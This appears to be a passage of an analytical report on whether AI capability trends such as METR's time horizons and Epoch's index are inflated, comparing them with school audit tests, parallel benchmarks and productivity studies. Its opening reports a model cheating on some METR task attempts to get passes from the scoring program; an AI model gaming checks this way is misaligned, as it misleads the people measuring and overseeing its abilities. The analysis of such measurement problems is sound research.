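In June 2026, METR gave three time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and said the figures were not robust. Such estimates can differ widely because β is small. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each 10-hour task. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in two.

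| Treatment of the cheated attempts | Success rate at 10 hours | Horizon if β = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 38% | about 4 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 10 hours |
| Count them as successes | 63% | about 24 hours |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as successes measures its ability to get a pass from the scoring program, which is not what readers of the chart want to know. Counting them as failures assumes the model would have failed without cheating, but it may have cheated only because cheating was quicker. Leaving them out assumes it would have done as well on those attempts as on the others, which overstates its ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed would give a better answer than any of these three rules, provided METR can find the loopholes.

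A trend can rise falsely at this step if newer models cheat more and the scoring program doesn't detect it. Strict scoring may instead hide a real improvement.

### The longer tasks of Time Horizon 2

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 with TH1.1 in January, but that was soon too few. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and METR could report only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

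On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On the new chart, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Measuring these lengths directly would be expensive, since one attempt at a 200-hour task takes five weeks of full-time work. But Cunningham's worry matters more as METR relies more on estimates. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon grows from 16 hours to 64 in about seven months.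 If the estimates are accurate at 16 hours but double the true length at 64, the horizon has only reached 32 hours, and the true doubling time is about seven months.

A new suite's results also have to be consistent with the old one's. Suppose a model's time horizon is 12 hours on TH1.1 and 20 hours on TH2. A chart that switched suites at that point would show about three months of progress that never happened. METR dealt with this when it introduced TH1.1 by re-estimating 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring but not a strict test, because those intervals typically extended a factor of two in each direction. Agreement between TH1.1 and TH2 on models tested on both matters more for a trend line that covers the two suites than the size of either suite.

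TH2's doubling time of 3.6 months matches a calculation from early 2026. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year after the release of TH1.1, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figure doesn't show that slowdown, though a doubling time fitted to many months of models would be slow to reveal one.

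METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgment, and the results were weaker. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but press accounts differ on whether any came close. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks address part of Witkin's criticism. He argued that METR's earlier tasks were unrealistic because a program could score all of them, none involved working with other agents, and few penalized mistakes. Naam likewise says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring selects clear-cut tasks over messy ones. The results suggest that the horizons overstate AI's progress on research as a whole. But two kinds of task are a small sample, and usefulness scores for a design depend on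 the scorer.

We can't tell from poor results on judgment tasks whether progress on them is slower. Suppose the horizon for such work were 40 times shorter than for ordinary software tasks but doubled just as fast. It would stay a little over five doublings behind, or about 19 months at the November pace. If it doubled half as fast, the gap would keep growing. METR would need results from several generations of models on the same judgment tasks to tell these cases apart.

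### Which parts of the trend are robust

The long exponential rise on METR's software tasks holds up in every reanalysis, but the recent acceleration is less certain. The table shows why, using a rough calculation from pairs of models. It uses Lee's figures for the horizons of GPT-4 (4 minutes) and GPT-5 (3 hours) and changes only the estimate for Opus 4.6, because Barry found that most of these choices affected earlier models much less.

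| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Doubling time since GPT-4 (35 months) | Doubling time since GPT-5 (6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | 4.7 months | 3.0 months |
| Same β for every model | about 8 h 20 min | 5.0 months | 4.1 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 5.2 months | 4.8 months |
| Private tasks, corrected for noisy lengths | 5 h 20 min | 5.5 months | 7.2 months |

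The estimates for Opus 4.6 differ by more than a factor of two. The choice of estimate changes the doubling time by less than a fifth when the trend is measured over nearly three years. But when it is measured over six months, progress was either more than twice as fast as the original chart's seven months per doubling or no faster, depending on the estimate used.

METR's own fit to TH1.1 also depends on the start date. The doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, equivalent to growth by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17 per year. Growth probably sped up at some point after 2023, because TH2 also shows a fast pace, and its tasks leave the latest models further from the ceiling. But these results don't establish whether the doubling time is three months or four.

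Reanalysis can't remove the effect of test-specific preparation. Apart from TH2, all these studies use METR's record of which attempts passed, so any score inflation in that record carries over to every curve fitted to it. Leaving out the public tasks removes the easiest way for answers to leak, but practice on similar tasks can still raise scores on the private ones.

Kwa considers the slope more important than any single horizon. The original study extrapolated the trend and projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If we start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, AI would reach that horizon in spring 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or in spring 2028 with a doubling time of seven months. If we start from 5 hours 20 minutes instead, the dates are summer 2027 and the end of 2028. The choice of slope changes the forecast by more than a year, and the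 choice of starting level changes it by four to eight months.

Either way, the forecast is about tasks like METR's. Kwa points out that the tasks in the suite he worked on are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. He says that because no task in the suite includes repeated exchanges with a human, there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon means a model could replace a person on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone.

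## Checking a trend by repeating the measurement with another test

Reanalysing METR's results can't reveal score inflation in them. That takes a second measurement. The table lists five ways to get one.

| Check | What stays the same | What changes | Result that suggests an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit test | The subject and the population | Whether the score brings rewards | The gain is smaller without rewards |
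| Parallel test | The recipe for the questions | The questions themselves | Newer systems lose more points than older ones |
| Equal preparation | The models and the test | Every model first gets the same practice | Newer models lose their lead |
| Cutoff dates | The model | Whether a question came out before or after the model's training data ends | The score drops at the cutoff |
| Linking versions | Some of the models | The test | The tests disagree about how much the models improved |

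A system can pass some of these checks and fail others. If a developer trains a model heavily on multiple-choice questions, the model will also do well on new multiple-choice questions, so neither a parallel test nor a cutoff comparison will reveal the problem. Giving all models the same preparation before comparing them would reveal the advantage this training gave.

### Audit tests in schools

The audit test comes from research on schools. During the 1990s, several American states began to reward or penalise pupils, teachers and schools according to scores on a state test. To find out whether rising scores meant that pupils were learning more, researchers compared them with scores on a test of the same subject that carried no rewards. Teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for this second test, so

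inflation = gain on the rewarded test − gain on the audit test

The gains on the two tests have to be in the same unit to be compared. Researchers usually divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation rather than comparing pass rates, because the change in a pass rate depends on where the pass mark is. If every pupil improves by 0.3 standard deviations, the pass rate rises from 50% to 62% when the pass mark is at the old average, but only from 2.3% to 4.5% when the pass mark is two standard deviations higher.

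*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) applied this check to the "Texas miracle", a steep rise in scores on the state's own test, the TAAS. Pupils had to pass the TAAS to graduate from high school, and the results counted in evaluating teachers and principals. The audit test was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which outsiders give to a sample of pupils in each state.

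Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth-graders in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test, the TAAS, and by 0.13 on a national test, the NAEP. The difference of 0.18, more than half of the TAAS gain, is inflation. White fourth-graders nationwide gained about 0.05 on the NAEP, so at most 0.08 of the Texas NAEP gain can be due to anything specific to Texas. Black and Hispanic pupils in Texas gained up to 0.49 on the TAAS, but pupils of colour as a group gained only 0.15 on the NAEP.

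The gap between white and black pupils shrank quickly on the TAAS but grew slightly on the NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the TAAS as on the NAEP. In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on the NAEP, clearly more than pupils nationally, so part of the miracle was real, although the TAAS showed a much larger gain.

An audit test can mislead if it covers different material. If Texas teachers taught something well that only the TAAS tested, that learning shows up as inflation. Pupils may also try less hard when a score doesn't matter, but Klein and colleagues note that this shouldn't affect the gain if effort stays the same each year. Other errors made the inflation look smaller than it was. Some pupils already had nearly full marks on the TAAS and couldn't gain much more. Texas was also excluding more pupils with disabilities from testing,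 which probably raised its NAEP scores.

The findings came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how they seemed to contradict another study from the same research institute, RAND, which found that Texas did well on NAEP compared with other states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because a state can have good schools even when the gains on its own test exaggerate its progress.

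Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. Schools' average scores on these three tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88) but hardly at all with their average TAAS scores (−0.07 to 0.21). Twenty schools is a small sample, but chance would very rarely turn a true correlation of 0.8 into one near zero.

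But among individual pupils, the TAAS correlated moderately with the other tests. We would expect this combination if some schools coached much more than others. The better pupils in each school would still score higher, but a school's average would depend heavily on how much it had coached. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from these schools, which all came from one part of the state and weren't chosen to represent it.

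A district that changes its test unintentionally creates an audit test. Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported in 1991 that third-graders' average mathematics score in one district fell by about half a school year when the district switched to a new test. Within four years, scores on the new test had climbed back to the old level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when the district was still using it. The first drop could have occurred because the new test was harder or covered different topics. The later result is better evidence of score inflation because the old test hadn't changed.

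An equivalent check for AI would be to test new models on a benchmark that developers no longer train for. This would work less well than it does in schools, because most retired benchmarks are saturated and their questions remain on the web, where later models can still learn them.

### Parallel tests

The best-known parallel test is ImageNetV2. For years, researchers had compared image-recognition programs on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure, collecting new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and paying online workers to check the labels. Programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

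That looked like strong evidence of inflation, but the programs stayed in nearly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old images also went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. A line that roughly matches these results is

new score ≈ 1.1 × old score − 20

On this line, a program that scores 60% on the old images scores 46% on the new ones, and a program that scores 80% on the old images scores 68% on the new ones. The gap between the two programs is 20 points on the old test and 22 on the new one. The old scores overstated how well programs would do on new images, but they didn't exaggerate the improvement from one program to the next.

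In general, a trend is inflated only if the gap between the two tests grows:

inflation of the trend = gap for the newer system − gap for the older system

Here the gaps are 12 and 14 points, so the old test slightly understated progress. If developers had been fitting their programs ever more closely to the old images, the newer programs would have lost more points than the older ones.

Part of the 11-to-14-point drop came from the replication itself. Recht and colleagues wanted the new photographs to be as easy as the old ones, and judged this by the share of workers who agreed that a photograph matched its label. With few workers per photograph, that share depends partly on chance. The newly gathered photographs matched their labels less well on average, so more of those with a high share had reached it by chance. The same regression to the mean affects questions chosen because models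 failed them. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this effect left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) says that the pattern in ImageNetV2 is common among older machine-learning benchmarks. Small changes to the data often shift the scores, but the ranking of the systems stays surprisingly similar.

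Language models gave a more mixed result. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems whose questions and answers have been public since 2021. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI had people write a new set, GSM1k, to match it in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and those that could more readily reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop more. Many of the leading models dropped little or not at all. A trend line through the best models' GSM8K scores was therefore roughly right, but those scores would have understated the gap between a leading model and a smaller one that had overfitted.

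Competitions provide a new parallel test every year. In 2025, the MathArena project tested models on mathematics contests soon after the questions came out. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American school contest, but the best models also did well in newer, harder contests. These contests have few questions, however. The AIME has 30 a year, so a model with a true success rate of 80% will typically score about 7 points too high or too low by chance. Difficulty also varies from year to year, so a 10-point drop for one model proves little.

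A parallel test can check a trend only if the same systems take both tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 older models on MMLU, the general knowledge test, with 72 newer models on MMLU-Pro, a version designed to be harder. The newer models' scores are clearly higher, but because the models and the test both changed, the total scores can't distinguish better models from contamination. The paper argues that evaluators should publish the result for every question. An analyst could then see, for example, whether a model's gains came mostly from questions whose answers were on the web.

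### Giving every model the same preparation

Researchers can train all models for a test instead of trying to find out which ones have already been trained for it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 language models and divided them into those from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the early stages of training.

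Newer models usually have more computing power behind them, so the researchers first had to allow for that. They fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power its developer used for pretraining (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text), and r is the score from guessing. Below the threshold c, models only guess, and above it accuracy rises steadily with log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models with the same computing power. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

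The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it again. The models practiced on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead disappeared.

| Test | Newer models' lead, in points | Difference after equal training, in either direction |
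|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

ARC Challenge, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI, consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. Both helped to identify what the newer models had learned. The usual version of each test doesn't give the model a list of options. The evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and the newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by more than 11 points. Their lead on MMLU nearly vanished when the researchers removed the list of options. So the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and didn't necessarily know more. Memorised answers are unlikely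 to explain the difference, because they would probably have helped in both formats.

The researchers also reversed the experiment by giving only some of the older models practice. The practice put them ahead of the same models without it by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Training both groups on the same material removed these leads too.

After the practice, models trained with more computing power still scored higher, and the scores followed this trend more closely than before, so equal preparation hadn't hidden the differences by pushing every model to the same ceiling. To check whether the training settings favored the older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each newer model on MMLU and kept the original ones for the older models. The difference between the two groups was still only about half a point.

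The result compares models with equal computing power, and developers kept using more, so it doesn't mean that models stopped improving in 2023. The preparation is still valuable, because users benefit from a model that already has useful skills. Adjusted scores measure how good a model could become with practice, while ordinary scores measure how good it is when released. A forecaster who expects past gains to continue needs to know which of these has been rising, because a developer can teach a model the multiple-choice format only once.

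The same method helps with the dispute over sudden jumps in ability. Schaeffer and colleagues had traced many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but the jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a smooth score based on the probabilities a model gives to the answers. Without practice, models began to beat guessing at about 10²² operations of pretraining. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, and a straight line against log C fitted the scores much better. Part of the apparent jump therefore occurred because models with enough pretraining had picked up the test's format without being taught it.

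In a larger study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether benchmarks agree more when models are equally prepared for them. They trained 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Equal preparation raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from about 76%. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks may therefore reflect uneven preparation, though some disagreement remained.

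Outsiders can't easily apply this check to the leading models of 2026. The largest model in the first study had 70 billion parameters and the largest in the second had 14 billion. Some companies make it hard to train their models further, and many newer benchmarks come without practice material.

### Questions from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when its training data ended. An evaluator can therefore compare the model's scores on test questions made public before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop after the cutoff suggests contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, which found that models often do better on datasets that were already public during their training.

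But the later questions may simply be harder. Testing a second model with a later cutoff can help separate the two explanations. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Questions from 2023 | Questions from 2024 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at the end of 2023 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Cutoff at the end of 2024 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

The second model could have seen both sets, so its 5-point drop probably reflects harder questions. If the harder questions would also lower the first model's score by 5 points, contamination accounts for the other 15 points of its drop. This assumes that the second model had equal exposure to both sets, but older questions have usually had more time to spread across the web.

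The 2023 study, by Manley Roberts and colleagues, also counted how often each programming problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a model has memorised solutions, it should do better on problems that appear there more often, but only among those from before its cutoff. A difference in difficulty alone wouldn't produce this pattern.

A developer's stated cutoff may be wrong for later stages of training, which can include newer material. The check also doesn't detect practice on the same kind of task, which helps with old and new questions alike. Almost all the models in the equal-preparation study came out after MMLU and GSM8K were public. Both older and newer models could have seen the questions, so the tests' publication date alone couldn't explain why the newer ones did better.

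Zhang and colleagues checked their rankings against text written after all 61 models had come out. They collected encyclopedia articles, forum posts and scientific papers from 2025 and measured how well each model predicted them. For models not yet trained to follow instructions, the resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after equal preparation, with an average τ of 0.78. Leaked test questions can't have produced the ranking on the new text, so they probably don't explain most of the benchmark rankings that match it. For instruction-tuned models, which have had this further training, the agreement was only 0.51. Such training tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text, so the check is much less informative about the products people use.

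### Linking old and new tests

A test that stays useful for only a year or two can't show a long trend by itself. Analysts can link several tests if they have scores for enough models on more than one test. They run older models on the new test and newer models on the old one, then place all the models and tests on a single scale.

The usual method is item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI and assumed that

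score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped curve that METR also uses. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is large if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

As an invented example of the linking, suppose α is 1 for both tests and the old test's difficulty is 0. Inverting the curve gives C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score of p.

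1. An early model scores 50% on the old test, so its capability is 0.
2. A later model scores 90% on the old test, so its capability is 2.2.
3. The same later model scores only 20% on the new test, which must therefore be 1.4 units harder than the model is capable. Its difficulty is 3.6.
4. A recent model takes only the new test and scores 80%. Its capability is 3.6 + 1.4 = 5.0.

The early and the recent model never took the same test, but they are 5.0 units apart on this scale. That estimate relies on the middle model to link the two tests. Suppose that 10 of the middle model's 90 points on the old test came from test-specific preparation. Without that preparation, it would have scored 80%, which puts its capability at 1.4, the new test's difficulty at 2.8, and the recent model's capability at 4.2. The link would then have exaggerated the total gain by about a fifth, even though the recent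 model's own score was not inflated.

More models in the middle reduce this risk. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which measures how the price of AI services falls after adjusting for quality, first fits ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models and still distinguish between recent ones. This prevents newer benchmarks with few results from distorting the scale.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. They left out models that had taken three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and values of α together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, and they fixed both by using one benchmark as a reference.

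This method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores all other models relative to them. The current version also uses Bayesian statistics to include uncertainty in the results.

On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit used no release dates, so nothing in the method forced the line to be straight. Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicted METR's time horizons well, with R² = 0.85 (1 would mean perfect prediction). The relationship was

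time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

An extra 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. This supports METR's trend, but the high R² makes the support look stronger than it is, because both measures rise over time and any two steadily rising measures will correlate. It would be more convincing if models that were unusually good for their release date on one measure were also unusually good on the other.

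Differences between harnesses can distort such a scale, because many of the scores come from outside sources that used different ones and the calculation attributes the effect of a better harness to the model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a web summary of the paper, lists like-for-like scores among the things still to be built. Very hard benchmarks can also distort the scale. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the curve is almost flat, so the scores are little help in estimating exactly how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably too high.

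The size of a unit also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. An acceleration on such a scale can therefore come partly from the formula, as METR found with Anthropic's version of the index.

### When one number isn't enough

The equation assigns each model a single capability, but models have different strengths. Zhang and colleagues found that a single factor explained 70% of the variation in their 61 models' scores under ordinary testing and 86% after equal preparation. Some of the apparent differences in models' strengths may therefore come from differences in preparation.

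Analysts can look for such differences by comparing each model's actual score with the score its capability predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had concentrated on different things. These results don't show whether Anthropic's models were better at programming in general or only at SWE-bench Verified. The audits of SWE-bench give reason to consider that the advantage was limited to that test, and a new set of programming tasks would help to check.

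A comparison of this kind only finds differences between models or tests. It can't find an error that all of them share. Suppose that developers train mainly on tasks that a program can grade, and that every benchmark in the index also consists of such tasks. Each model then gets a bonus B on every test, and its score depends on

(C + B) − D

The calculation cannot separate C from the bonus B, so its estimate of the model's capability is their sum. If the bonus grows by 0.1 units a year, an index that rises by 0.55 units a year reflects only 0.45 units of progress on work in general.

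Adding more benchmarks of the same kind doesn't help against preparation that raises scores on all of them. In an index that weights 41 tests equally, preparation that raises every score by one unit also raises the index by one unit. The index does protect well against preparation that helps on only one test, since a one-unit gain there raises the index by only about 0.02 units.

Agreement between two indexes has the same weakness if they are built from similar tests. *Messier* (2026), a collection of task-by-task results from AI agents, ranked 74 models in almost the same order as the ECI (rank correlation 0.84). The order therefore probably doesn't depend on Epoch's choice of benchmarks, but both rely on benchmark tasks. *Frontier Lag* replaced the ECI with ratings from Chatbot Arena, and the two main findings it rechecked this way kept the same direction. This is useful evidence because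 Arena visitors' questions don't come from a fixed test, but the direction of a result is much easier to reproduce than the steepness of a trend.

The choice of benchmarks can also bias the slope. *General capability* points out that existing models influence the design of new benchmarks, and applies this to the ECI's 2024 acceleration. Designers aim new tests just beyond what current models can do. If models had been improving quickly at mathematics and programming and slowly at everything else, new benchmarks would probably have concentrated on those two subjects, and the index would have sped up. To check this, an analyst could fix the mix of subjects in advance, including some where models are improving slowly, and recalculate the index with that mix for every year.

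## Checking a trend against work done outside the test

Checking one benchmark against another can't detect training that raises scores on all benchmarks at once. To detect it, an analyst needs an outcome that developers haven't tuned their models for but that should improve if the ability is real, such as how long programmers take to finish their own tasks or what share of AI-written code a software project accepts.

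Automation of real work already seemed to lag behind test results in the spring of 2025. METR had just reported that the best AI system could do roughly hour-long tasks about half the time. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why, if that was so, people weren't automating more of their work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, for example, but billions of people were still writing them.

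### What to predict in advance

An analyst who looks for outcomes only after the scores are out can nearly always find one that fits the trend. In a fair test, the analyst states before anyone collects the data which outcome should change, by how much and after how long.

The size takes some calculation. Suppose AI makes certain tasks s times as fast, these tasks take up a share f of working time, and people use AI on a share u of them. By Amdahl's law, the work as a whole speeds up by

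1 / (1 − u · f · (1 − 1/s))

If s is 4, f is 50% and everyone uses the tool, the work should go 1.6 times as fast. A measured gain of only 8% would have at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | s | f | u | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test is inflated | 1.18 | 50% | 100% | 1.08 |
| The ability is real but narrow | 4 | 10% | 100% | 1.08 |
| The ability is real but people don't use it yet | 4 | 50% | 20% | 1.08 |

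We can't distinguish between these from total output, so a good study has to measure s, f and u separately. The prediction should include the delay because u usually rises slowly. Without a deadline, people who trust the benchmark can blame every disappointing result on slow adoption.

### METR's trials with working programmers

The cleanest way to measure s is a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran one for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects that the programmers had worked on for five years on average, and randomly decided whether AI could be used on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

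The programmers' own estimates were wrong, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which staff report how much faster they work. The slowdown is less certain, since the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. The finding also applies only to experts working on mature projects with the tools of early 2025.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The returning programmers' results changed in the direction you would expect from rising benchmark scores. However, the two trials' intervals overlap, and both later intervals include zero effect.

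METR doesn't trust the later numbers either, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One of them avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

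Missing tasks like these can hide much of the benefit. Suppose programmers withhold one task in five, AI halves the time for those, and it saves 4% on the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, the true saving is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 4% ≈ 13%

or about three times what the trial would measure. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis from 2026, got speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers, using some assumptions that deliberately favoured AI.

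Even the first trial had this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled keeping tasks out of the trial when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The problem gets worse as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. A series of such trials would therefore tend to understate the trend.

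### Whether maintainers would accept the code

At the time of the first trial, the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model that good might be expected to save programmers time, but that depends on whether they can use its solutions. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and getting a solution from an AI and checking it takes 20 minutes. If the solution is usable with probability m, and the programmer otherwise starts again, the expected time in minutes is

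20 + (1 − m) × 60

With m at 50%, the task takes 50 minutes on average. With m at 25%, it takes 65 minutes, and the AI has slowed the programmer down.

METR (2026) measured how many solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests are good enough to use. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The sample covered 95 problems and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know who had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

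After this adjustment, acceptance rates still averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores, and about half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

The evidence on growth is weaker. METR found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 15.5 points a year. Together, these figures imply that the score rose about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance about 18. Both improved quickly, but adjusted acceptance improved only about two thirds as fast as the score.

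This difference isn't robust. If the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out, it falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the score. METR's study is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench scores overstate how many usable solutions models produce, but only weak evidence that they overstate the rate of improvement.

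The models also had one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would get. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely changed, but many solutions that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. A yes-or-no outcome can hide this kind of progress, as an all-or-nothing benchmark can.

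### A company that set out to double its output

A trial of a few hours per task can't show what happens as people get used to a tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. This target put the outcome, the size of the increase and the deadline on record, although it was meant to motivate staff, not to test a benchmark.

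The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two other statistical methods estimated an average adoption effect of 14–18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

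Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising afterwards, reaching roughly double after nine months. Someone checking the target after a few months would have concluded that the tools were disappointing. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance. This fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, which used mature projects.

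He and colleagues found little sign that developers had responded to the company's pull request target by splitting their work into smaller pieces or submitting trivial changes. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The target did not cover code review. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated review covered about 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses problems that take longer to appear. The study shows that people produced more code, but not how much the extra code was worth.

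It can't show that better models caused the increase either. When He and colleagues looked for jumps after three model releases, they also tested an invented release in August 2025 as a control, and it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of a better model from that of more practice.

A large gain in coding can also shrink by the time the software is released. If coding accounts for 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives

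1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

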